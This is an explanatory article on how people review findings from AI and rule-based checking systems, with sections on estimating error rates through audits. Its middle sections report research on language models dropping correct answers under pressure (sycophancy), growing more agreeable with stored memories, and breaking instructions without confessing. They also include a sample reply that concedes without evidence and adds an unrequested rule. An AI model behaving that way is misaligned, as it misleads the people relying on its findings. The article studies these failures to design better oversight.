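People find it harder to notice when the system has wrongly found nothing than when it has raised a false alarm. The owner can check a false alarm by looking at the place it identifies, but a false "all clear" gives her no reason to look anywhere, and she can catch it only by doing the whole search herself.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of FeedbackWriter, a tool that helps teaching assistants comment on economics essays, with 354 students and 11 assistants at the University of Michigan. For each item in the marking guide, the tool highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the student has met the requirement, and suggests a comment. The assistant can reverse the judgement with a checkbox and has to insert any comment herself. In interviews, the assistants said that the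 AI tended to be too strict, and that they preferred this to leniency. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

This evidence comes from interviews, and Lu and colleagues did not measure how often assistants missed each kind of error. The assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements and kept the rest. They said they made up their own minds before checking the AI's view, but the tool didn't enforce that order. When an expert separately marked 60 essays, the AI scoring system, which used the same method, agreed with her on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements. She disagreed with the AI more often than the assistants did, so they may have left some errors in place, though she marked different essays and had her own standards.

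How often people correct a machine also depends on the clarity of the question. Assistants reversed an average of 4.74 judgements per first draft in the first assignment and 0.67 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second assignment's clearer marking guide. For example, an instruction to discuss the policy choices covered in class became one to list at least two policies, and the guide named the acceptable ones. "Did the firm pay for this delivery twice?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is this payment suspicious?", which is as vague as the original instruction.

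In the ad study, reviewers marked a script problem in 88 reviews, and the script-checking model had passed the ad in 60 of them. A tool that skipped the script question whenever the model passed an ad would not have asked it in those 60 reviews. Anoki therefore asks reviewers every question on every ad. Checking all 10,000 invoices the same way would be too expensive, so the accounts department needs to audit a random sample of those the system didn't flag.

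### Judging before seeing the finding

One remedy is to ask owners for their own judgement before showing them the machine's finding. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-review tool in which reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can open the AI's, which then appears beside theirs with the differences highlighted. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether this improves the reviewers' decisions.

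If the owner answers before she sees the finding, her first answer can't be a copy of the machine's. But she may miss a defect that the finding would have shown her. In the ad study, people who worked without the findings missed many defects, if the findings were correct. The log should therefore keep her answers from both before and after she saw the finding. If she changes her mind and cites a document she had overlooked, the finding probably helped her. If she changes it without new evidence, she may have deferred to the machine.

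For invoices, the software could show the head of accounts two payments and ask whether they were for the same purchase, without showing her the system's claim or its probability of 0.8. She might still guess that the system has flagged any pair it shows her. Mixing in some pairs it hasn't flagged would make the question fairer but add work. Because asking this way takes extra time, it makes sense to do it for a random portion of the findings and compare her answers with those she gives in the ordinary way.

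### Required reasons and fewer findings

Requiring a reason for each dismissal is easy, but owners can satisfy the requirement without thinking. In the Alabama hospital, the most common reason, given for 42.8% of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Only 0.4% of overrides had the reason "Allergy information not correct", the one that would help someone correct the patient's record.

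Some reasons only postpone the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of cases, and their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. A maintainer can't learn from these reasons whether the alert was right. A finding log should record such answers as "not yet decided" and bring the finding back on a set date.

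A required reason works better if it names something another person can check, such as the delivery note number. The screen should have no default option, and it should ask for the same evidence when the owner confirms a finding, since otherwise confirming becomes the easier choice.

Another approach is to show owners fewer findings. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review of earlier work, providers pay less attention to each alert as the number per patient visit rises. The review describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. The improved acceptance doesn't show whether the centre also lost important warnings.

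The ad study shows how large that loss can be. With a stricter threshold, the product-checking model would have flagged 21 of the 120 labelled scenes instead of 56, and its precision would have risen from 46% to 71%. But it would have caught 15 of the 29 defective scenes instead of 26. Agarwaal and colleagues kept the looser setting because a reviewer can reject a false flag with one click, while a missed defect can reach customers. If an accounts department caps the number of findings, it should rank them by the money at stake as well as by probability. The log should mark the rest as "not shown" so nobody mistakes them for dismissals.

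### Second readers and planted cases

A second reader can catch one person's carelessness if she works independently. In the ad study, reviewers who had all seen the same findings agreed fairly well about the product, with a kappa of 0.61 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). The two people who worked without findings had a kappa of only 0.17. Part of the agreement in the main round may therefore have come from the shared findings, so a firm can't treat three matching verdicts as three independent confirmations.

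Low agreement can also mean that the question is vague or there is too little evidence, and adding readers won't help much in those cases. A second reader is most useful for high-stakes findings and a random sample of the rest. She should not see the system's claim or the first verdict, and the firm needs to decide beforehand who rules when the two readers disagree.

Planted cases test the owner directly. Airport scanners use Threat Image Projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives several reasons for planting threats: it gives screeners more targets to find, provides frequent feedback that real work rarely offers, and lets the airport measure performance.

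Airports need more targets because people are worse at finding rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reviews experiments in which targets appeared in, for example, 2% of images instead of 50%. When targets were rare, participants found a smaller share of them, decided faster that nothing was there, and raised fewer false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at fewer objects. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1% of real baggage checks and cancer screenings. Experience may not prevent the effect in document checks, since Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) report in *When experience does not promote expertise* that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when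 these are rare.

An owner may miss a true finding when true ones are rare, or confirm a false one too quickly when false ones are rare. It is unclear whether planting cases solves this problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), which tests planted cases, notes that earlier research found the effect hard to reduce. Planted cases are therefore easier to justify as a way to measure an owner's accuracy than as a way to improve it.

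In the invoice example, an analyst could plant 20 false findings and 20 true ones, built from old cases with changed names and dates, to check whether the head of accounts confirms findings automatically or dismisses them out of habit. If she rejects 16 of the 20 false findings, her rejection rate for false findings is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. The software should reveal each planted case as soon as she answers, so that she doesn't phone a supplier about a payment that never happened. The analyst should exclude planted cases from the confirmation rate. The firm should tell her in advance that it plants cases, because an owner who feels tricked may stop cooperating.

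### Owners who gain from a dismissal

These remedies depend on the owner wanting the right answer, but sometimes she would rather the finding were false. The head of accounts may have approved the second payment herself, or her bonus may depend on a low error rate. A developer who confirms a bug may have to delay a release to fix it. Even an owner with no such motive may lean towards dismissing a finding, because that often spares her further work.

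An owner with a conflict of interest may still be right to dismiss a finding, and she may be the only person who knows what happened, so she should keep supplying the documents and her explanation. But if the finding concerns her own decision, or if her pay or reputation depends on the answer, somebody else should give the final verdict. This could be an internal auditor who doesn't report to her or, for a serious bug, a developer from another team. GitHub's sample record shows one such arrangement, in which a colleague refuses a developer's request to dismiss an alert.

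The person who maintains the system shouldn't decide either, since she benefits if its findings are true. Someone whose bonus depends on the amount of money recovered has the same interest in confirming them. The log should include the owner's answer, the independent verdict next to it, and the reason the decision moved to another person.

Sending every such finding to an auditor may cost too much. A small firm could send only those above a certain amount, plus a random selection of the smaller dismissals, and tell owners that any dismissal may be reviewed. It could also compare how often the head of accounts dismisses findings about payments she approved with how often she dismisses others. A large difference would be a reason to look at the documents, although it may only mean that she checks her own payments more carefully.

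Owners may also try to avoid the decision. In the study of the kidney-disease alert, some doctors who overrode the alert commented that the matter was another doctor's responsibility. They may have been right, so the software should let an owner pass a finding to a named colleague and treat it as unanswered until that colleague responds.

### The hours a quarter's findings take

At three minutes each, the 1,000 findings in the invoice example take the head of accounts 50 hours a quarter, or nearly four hours a week. The firm shouldn't expect the system to save her time. In the ad study, a typical review took 4.1 minutes with findings on screen and 2.9 minutes without. At $20 an hour, that is about $1.40 per review with findings and $1.00 without. In the FeedbackWriter trial, the assistants spent about as long on grading with the AI as without it, though their students produced better revisions.

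The remedies add to the total. The times below are assumptions for the example, and a firm should replace them with its own.

| Task | Amount of work | Hours per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Check every finding | 1,000 findings, 3 minutes each | 50 |
| Note the evidence for each verdict | 1,000 findings, 30 seconds each | 8.3 |
| Judge before seeing the finding | 100 findings, 2 extra minutes each | 3.3 |
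| Get a second reader | 100 findings, 3 minutes each | 5 |
| Answer planted cases | 40 cases, 3 minutes each | 2 |

This comes to about 69 hours, not counting the time to prepare the planted cases or settle disagreements. Spreading the work out is probably better than leaving it for the end of the quarter, given how one reviewer's attention faded in the ad study. About 15 findings per working day would take 46 minutes.

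If the head of accounts has only 17 hours to check the 1,000 findings, she can spend one minute on each or three minutes on a third of them. If she rushes through them all, many of her verdicts may be little more than guesses, even though the log will look more complete. It would be better to check about 330 properly, choosing most by the amount at stake and the rest at random, and leave the others unanswered.

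## How the system should respond when told it is wrong

When the head of accounts dismisses a finding, the software can handle her answer in four ways. The right one depends on the reason she gives and the documents she cites.

| Response | When it fits | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the claim and name the mistake | Her evidence shows that the claim was untrue | The supplier's statement lists two invoices, so the rule mistook similar numbers for a repeat |
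| Follow her decision and keep the claim on file | She accepts the claim but won't act on it | The firm paid a 3-euro charge twice |
| Ask for the missing fact | She cites no evidence, or she can't tell | "Which delivery does the payment of 17 March cover?" |
| Mark the finding as contested and send it to a second person | Her evidence leaves something important unexplained, and the sum is large enough to matter | There are two delivery notes, but the invoice numbers differ by one digit |

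When the system withdraws a finding, it should say what it got wrong. If it only says "Sorry, you're right", the maintainer doesn't know what to fix, and the owner can't notice that the software misread her reason. Keeping the claim on file is also appropriate for true findings that she already knew about or that no longer apply. If the system asks her a question, it should ask for one fact that could change the outcome. If she doesn't reply, her dismissal stands, and the system logs that no evidence supports it.

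For a contested finding, the second person should receive the documents and a neutral question, such as "How many invoices did the supplier send for these deliveries?"

### Who decides, and what is true

The head of accounts decides whether the firm asks for its money back, but her decision doesn't change how many times the firm paid. So the log should keep her decision and the state of the evidence in separate fields. For a contested finding, the first field reads "dismissed", so nobody contacts the supplier, and the second reads "contested" until a document or the second person settles the question.

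When an owner dismisses a finding, the system should object only once, only about a specific piece of unexplained evidence, and raise the matter again only if a new document arrives. These limits matter because there is a reasonable case against contesting dismissals at all. Owners often have information the system lacks, and each objection takes up their time. Contesting every dismissal would add to alert fatigue, and some owners might confirm a false finding just to stop the objections.

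### How language models react to a challenge

In some systems, a language model writes the reply and decides whether to withdraw the claim. The model can abandon a correct answer without new evidence, which researchers call sycophancy, or keep a wrong answer despite good evidence.

Early tests found models easy to sway. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the FlipFlop experiment (2023), asking "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. SycEval (2025) tested models on mathematics and medical questions, disputing their answers with rebuttals that ranged from plain contradiction to an invented citation. It found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, but *PARROT* (2025) notes that most of the changes it counted were from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) objects that SycEval uses the same label for giving in to pressure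 and for accepting a valid correction.

The wording of an objection also affects how a model responds. In tests of small open models, Gupta and colleagues found that models adopted the user's answer 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the objection named a specific alternative. An owner who writes "the second payment was for another delivery" may therefore sway a model more than one who writes "this is wrong", even if neither offers proof.

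Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much models overreact. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice attributed to a second model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The second model didn't exist, so the researchers could control its advice. They showed the first model its own answer in some runs and hid it in others.

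When the advice contradicted its first answer, Google's Gemma 3 12B switched 85.0% of the time if the prompt hid that answer and 39.2% if the prompt showed it. Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence beyond what was justified, even when it received no advice. But with its answer hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, would allow. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The correct new confidence is

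(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so the model should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would take its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch.

Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the prompt hid both its first answer and the advice. This suggests rechecking a dismissed finding with any new documents, but without the original claim or the owner's verdict. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this on findings, and their adviser was a fictitious model rather than a responsible person.

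### Current models

Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models in conversations where a user repeats a demand over four turns, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. More capable and more recent models gave in less often. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that, in a smaller panel of 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Many of the conversations involve requests for forged documents or for praise of a bad plan, so these rates are weak evidence of how models handle disputed invoices.

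*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to a mistaken dismissal. It gave 13 models 200 engineering problems about the forces in a framework of bars. In a separate run, it showed each model a correct solution and a message from a student who insisted the solution was wrong and claimed that friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with it.

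| Model | Problems it solved | Correct solutions it confirmed despite the student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Even on problems they had solved themselves, models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the correct solutions. Ability explains only part of the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved slightly more problems than Gemini 4 Argon but gave in to the student far more often. Apostolakis and colleagues did not ask about the same solutions in neutral words, so some rejections may be ordinary mistakes. The student's message also cited a professor and an answer key, which would give anyone some reason for doubt.

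### The cost of firmness

A model that resists unfounded objections may also resist good ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that conflicted with their own. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so by rarely switching, Opus 5 also missed valid corrections. Instructions not to defer to the user made models less likely to adopt suggestions from either the user or the trusted source.

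*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When users challenged its responses to answerable questions, the Claude model kept about 98% of its correct answers. Of its wrong answers, it kept 57–59%, corrected only 12–24%, and changed the rest in ways that were still wrong.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B became 33 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also 54 points less likely to correct a wrong one when shown a reference note. Even before this training, the models corrected fewer wrong answers when the same evidence was presented as the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B corrected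 53.7% of its wrong answers after reading a reference note, but 40.0% when "I think" introduced the same text. The accounts software should therefore give the model the delivery note itself, rather than only the owner's statement that there was a second delivery.

### When a second look helps

A model also needs room to reason before it settles on an answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (word fragments), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%.

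Lee gives a simple formula for whether a challenge helps. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

The change is positive when *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that limit is about 76%. The model started at 66%, so the challenge added 5.7 points. The two very small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned about 42% of right answers and corrected only 12.5–14% of wrong ones. A challenge would help them only if fewer than about a quarter of their answers were initially right.

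Suppose the head of accounts dismisses 100 findings as untrue and is mistaken about 20 of them. A model with Qwen3-4B's rates would withdraw about 35 of the 80 false claims and 3 of the 20 true ones. It would end up right in about 52 cases, whereas accepting her word would be right in 80, so the model shouldn't overrule her. It could help slightly in choosing which dismissals to check, since the 63 claims it maintained would include about 17 of her 20 mistakes, compared with about 13 in 63 dismissals picked at random. A firm would have to measure the rates for its own model and findings, because rates measured on multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how a model handles invoices.

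The tone of a reply doesn't reliably show whether the model has changed its position. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. The software should therefore record the outcome from a separate required field that reads "maintained", "changed" or "withdrawn", instead of inferring it from an apology.

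### What memory adds

A system that has worked with one owner for months may store her past answers and preferences. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, an average of 90 queries each. They asked models for personal advice with and without this material, and had another model judge whether the responses were too agreeable. Adding a memory profile of the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even with invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

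Advice on personal conflicts can't be checked against a correct answer, so the effect on factual findings could be smaller. Later benchmarks test memory more closely. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases where a stored belief affects an answer that should be neutral and factual. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes false memories, where a user refers to something that is not in the stored record and the model agrees anyway. If an owner writes, "As I explained last month, this supplier always delivers twice," the software should look for that explanation in the log before relying on it.

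*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires. For findings, stored preferences should reasonably affect how the system presents a claim, such as its length or language, but not whether the system treats it as true. "Prefers short messages" belongs in the memory, but "Supplier X never double-bills" is a factual claim that needs a source and a date. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) recommends testing filters on what an agent writes to its memory. Such filters could keep one mistaken dismissal from being stored as fact.

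### Can a model report its own mistakes?

A system that reported its own errors would depend less on the owner to find them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a "confession", a separate report on whether it had followed each instruction and where it was uncertain. It rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowered the reward for the main answer.

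In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognised.

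False findings are often mistakes of that second kind. A confession might reveal that the model never opened the delivery notes it was supposed to check, but not that two deliveries happened to cost the same if the model has no document showing this.

Lee's results also suggest that partial self-knowledge has limited value. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a signal from inside Qwen3-4B would rank the right one higher about 81% of the time. Yet using such signals to decide when to make the model hold its answer raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee supplied perfect knowledge of which answers were right.

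*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks models whether their last response contained inaccurate statements or left out key facts. A model may treat such a question as a challenge and falsely admit an error. A maintainer can check for this by asking the same question about 50 findings that later proved true and 50 that proved false. If the model admits an error in 40 of the false findings and 35 of the true ones, its admissions do little to distinguish true findings from false ones.

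### Showing the system's record

Each new finding should come with a record of earlier findings of the same kind from the same version of the system, such as "Of the last 50 findings of this kind, you confirmed 30, dismissed 12 as untrue, dismissed 3 for other reasons and left 5 unanswered." Counts are better than a percentage alone because they show how much evidence there is. The software shouldn't present the counts as an accuracy rate. Contested findings need their own line, with the number that a second person later settled each way.

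Showing owners the system's track record can also mislead them. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compares several interface designs, reports that showing the AI's past performance probably led people to rely on it more even when it was wrong. Showing its confidence in each case worked better, since people followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a track record is the same for every finding of a given kind, so it can't help the owner identify the false ones.

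Confidence figures help only if they are accurate, and even deliberately understating them can do harm. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 participants switched to the AI's prediction more often when they could see its confidence. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people used an AI less when it understated its confidence, so their own accuracy improved less.

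Asking for corrections also affects the owner's opinion of the system. According to Microsoft, one benefit of corrections is that they remind users the system is imperfect and give them a sense of how well it works. But *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that asking for feedback lowered users' trust and their impression of the model's accuracy. An owner who spends her week correcting errors may underestimate the system, and an accurate record of its performance could help her judge it more fairly. The firm could test this by showing the record beside a random half of the findings and comparing her accuracy on planted cases with and without it.

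### Two replies to the same dismissal

On 3 April, the head of accounts dismissed the finding about the two payments of 4,180 euros because she had found two delivery notes. The supplier's statement later proved her wrong, but neither she nor the system had it yet. A reply that gives way might read:

> You're right, and apologies for the mistake. These were two separate deliveries, so the firm did not pay twice. The system will no longer flag similar payments to this supplier.

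In this reply, the system treats two deliveries as proof of two invoices, although the delivery notes don't show that. It apologises without identifying a mistake, and it turns one verdict into a rule she didn't ask for about future payments.

A better reply states the remaining evidence once:

> Your dismissal is on record. The delivery notes show two deliveries, which meets the test set for this finding, but they don't explain why the invoice numbers differ by only one digit. The supplier's next statement should show whether it sent one invoice or two. Until then, the log will list this finding as dismissed and contested. You don't need to do anything now.

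The second reply accepts what she has shown, including that the system's own test was met, and identifies the document that could settle the question. The reply would have been just as reasonable if the statement had listed two invoices. Shapira and colleagues likewise judge a model's change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by which answer later proves correct. If the statement did list two invoices, the software should withdraw the claim and record that the matching rule mistook two similar numbers for a typing error.

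## Measuring how often the system is wrong

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of findings, and companies count both differently. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. Semgrep's *How we built an AppSec AI that security researchers agree with* (2025) reports 96% agreement between the company's AI and its researchers. But *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found that developers acted on only 0.9% to 19.2% of the comments from four AI code reviewers, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of the comments from people. These tools may differ in quality, but we can't tell by how much from these figures, because each measures something different.

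### What the published figures count

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of findings that engineers answered. If they answered about 9%, the rate for CodeRabbit's comments in the study by Lin and colleagues, then 1% of all findings would be about 11% of the answered ones. The real answer rate may be higher, which would bring the 11% closer to 1%.

Semgrep's Assistant is an AI that labels the findings of the company's code scanner as likely true or likely false. Semgrep's researchers also labelled more than 2,000 findings. Assistant's labels matched theirs on 96% of the findings they considered true, but on only 41% of those they considered false. A program that called every finding true would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

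Overall agreement was much lower than 96%. An early version of Assistant agreed with the researchers on about 91% of true findings, 25% of false ones and 55% of all findings, which implies that about 45% of the findings were true. With the same mix, the later version would have an overall agreement of about 66%, and would be right about 92% of the time when it labeled a finding false. That may be accurate enough to hide doubtful findings from developers, which is how Semgrep uses Assistant.

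A few months later, in *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers* (Li and Jayaram, 2025), Semgrep reported that customers who audit Assistant's decisions agree with more than 96% of them. These customers chose whether to audit and could see the AI's decision when they did, which may have swayed them. Semgrep also lets Assistant act only on findings where it is likely to be right. When GPT-5 came out, accuracy stayed about the same and Assistant dismissed more false positives. Readers therefore need both the agreement rate and the share of findings that Assistant handled, which was about 60%.

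The code-change figures measure whether developers acted on a comment, not whether it was correct. Sun and colleagues used language models to decide whether each comment made a specific suggestion and whether later changes to the same file carried it out. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models were about 91.5% accurate at identifying those that developers had acted on. About 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool made no specific suggestion, so there was nothing to carry out. Excluding comments without a specific suggestion raises the share that led to changes from 4% to 7% for that tool, and from 60% to 75% for human reviewers. Developers may also ignore a correct comment because the fix can wait.

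The tools in that study ran on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the low rates are poor evidence about current reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of comments from the company's own reviewer, and that more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Neither number is a reliable success rate, because reactions are voluntary and a developer who leaves the code unchanged doesn't necessarily object to the comment.

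### Owners who never answer

Semgrep had reason to distrust its users' feedback on Assistant. Before the researchers labelled any findings, feedback suggested that users agreed with Assistant more than 90% of the time, but the first comparison with the researchers' labels showed 55% agreement. Users had to type a command to give feedback, and the company worried that disappointed users would move on without doing so. Missing feedback may explain only part of the gap, since users and researchers judged different findings and may have had different standards.

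Non-response biases an error rate when the people who answer have different experiences from those who don't. At Google, for example, the Tricorder platform produced an average of 93,000 findings a day and received 716 positive and 48 negative reactions, according to figures quoted in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives* (Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues). The negative reactions were 0.05% of the findings and 6% of the reactions, but neither percentage is an error rate.

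Treating silence as rejection would also be a mistake. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers on GitHub. Developers had marked between 54.8% and 72.9% of them as resolved, depending on the reviewer. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 had a reply. In a sample of 470 unresolved discussions, developers called the suggestion incorrect in 67. In another 114, they agreed with the AI or fixed the problem but didn't mark the comment as resolved.

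Lin and colleagues' data shows that a log with few replies can establish little about how often a system is wrong. In 7,570 replies, developers rejected CodeRabbit's comment because the problem didn't exist. That is 24% of the comments with a reply and 2.3% of all comments. The error rate would be 2.3% if all the comments without a reply were correct, and 93% if they were all wrong.

### What the verdicts alone can establish

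Suppose that by the end of the quarter, the head of accounts has confirmed 420 of the 1,000 findings in the invoice example, dismissed 80 as untrue and 100 as not worth acting on, and left 400 unanswered. Normally, "not worth acting on" means that the claim is true. But these 100 findings concern very small sums, so she didn't check whether they were true and left that field blank.

The firm could calculate two error rates from this log. The owner marked 80 of the 1,000 findings as wrong, which is 8%. But she judged the truth of only 500 findings, and 80 of 500 is 16%. The 8% rate is correct only if all the unjudged findings are true, and the 16% rate is correct only if they are wrong as often as the ones she judged.

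Without either assumption, at least 80 findings are untrue if all her verdicts are right. The total rises to 580 if the 100 small sums and the 400 unanswered findings are untrue as well. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 58%, or outside that range if some of her verdicts are wrong.

Reminding the owner to answer would narrow the range of possible error rates, but it would also encourage hurried verdicts. Having someone else carefully check a random sample takes less work.

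### Auditing a random sample

An auditor draws 50 findings at random from each of the four groups. She checks each one against the bank statement, the delivery notes and the supplier's statement, without seeing the head of accounts' verdict.

| Group | Findings | Checked | Untrue in the sample | Estimated untrue in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 420 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 42 |
| Dismissed as untrue | 80 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 64 |
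| Dismissed as not worth acting on | 100 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 |
| Unanswered | 400 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 75 | 286 |

The estimated error rate is 286 ÷ 1,000, or 28.6%. Dividing the 75 untrue findings by the 200 she checked would give 37.5%, which is too high because the sample heavily over-represents the 80 findings dismissed as untrue. Each group has to be weighted by its size in the log.

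This is a stratified estimate. If *N* is the total number of findings, *Nₕ* the number in group *h*, *nₕ* the number checked in that group and *pₕ* the share of those that were untrue, then

error rate = Σ (*Nₕ* ÷ *N*) × *pₕ*

standard error = √[ Σ (*Nₕ* ÷ *N*)² × *pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*) ÷ *nₕ* ]

where Σ means adding up the four groups. In the example, the sum inside the root is 0.000318 + 0.000020 + 0.000032 + 0.000768 = 0.001138, and the standard error is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 35%. Multiplying each group's term by (1 − *nₕ* ÷ *Nₕ*) accounts for the fact that the auditor checked a large part of the smaller groups. It narrows the interval by about half a point at each end.

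About two thirds of the uncertainty comes from the unanswered findings, because that group is large and its findings were hard to predict. The next audit should check more of them. The most efficient way to split the same 200 checks is in proportion to *Nₕ* × √[*pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*)], which gives about 64 confirmed findings, 16 dismissed as untrue, 20 dismissed as not worth acting on and 100 unanswered. This would reduce the margin of error from 6.6 to 5.5 points.

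The audit also measures the owner's accuracy. She judged 500 findings and dismissed 80 of them as untrue, which gives an error rate of 16%. An estimated 16 of those dismissals and 42 of her confirmations were mistaken, and correcting them raises the rate to 21%. The rest of the difference between 16% and 28.6% comes from the findings she didn't judge, which were untrue more often.

The auditor won't be able to settle some cases either, for example because the supplier has closed down. She should report these separately instead of replacing them with easier ones, since hard cases may be wrong more often. If she can't settle 4 of the 50 unanswered findings, those 4 represent about 32 findings in the log. The firm can then calculate the error rate twice, once assuming all 32 are true and once assuming all 32 are untrue. At three minutes per finding, the whole audit takes 10 hours.

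Whether 28.6% is too high depends on what the errors cost. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected benefit of showing a finding:

(chance it is right × money saved) − cost of checking − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a finding costs the firm 2 euros and a false alarm costs another 5 euros in phone calls. A finding about a 50-euro payment is then worth about 0.714 × 50 − 2 − 0.286 × 5 = 32 euros on average. A finding about a 3-euro payment loses the firm about 1.30 euros on average. The system breaks even on payments of about 4.80 euros, if its error rate is the same for small sums as for large ones.

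### Estimating what the system missed

A system can produce few false findings and still miss many problems. *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that had no author-identified false positives but missed half of the problems human reviewers had found. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which incomplete comments were the most frequent problem with AI review, and 54% of developers encountered them at least half the time.

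To estimate the misses in the invoice example, the auditor draws 300 of the 9,000 invoices that the system didn't flag and searches for double payments as if no system existed. She finds 6, which is 2%. In all 9,000 invoices, that suggests 180 missed double payments. The system correctly reported 1,000 − 286 = 714, so its recall is

714 ÷ (714 + 180) = 714 ÷ 894 ≈ 80%.

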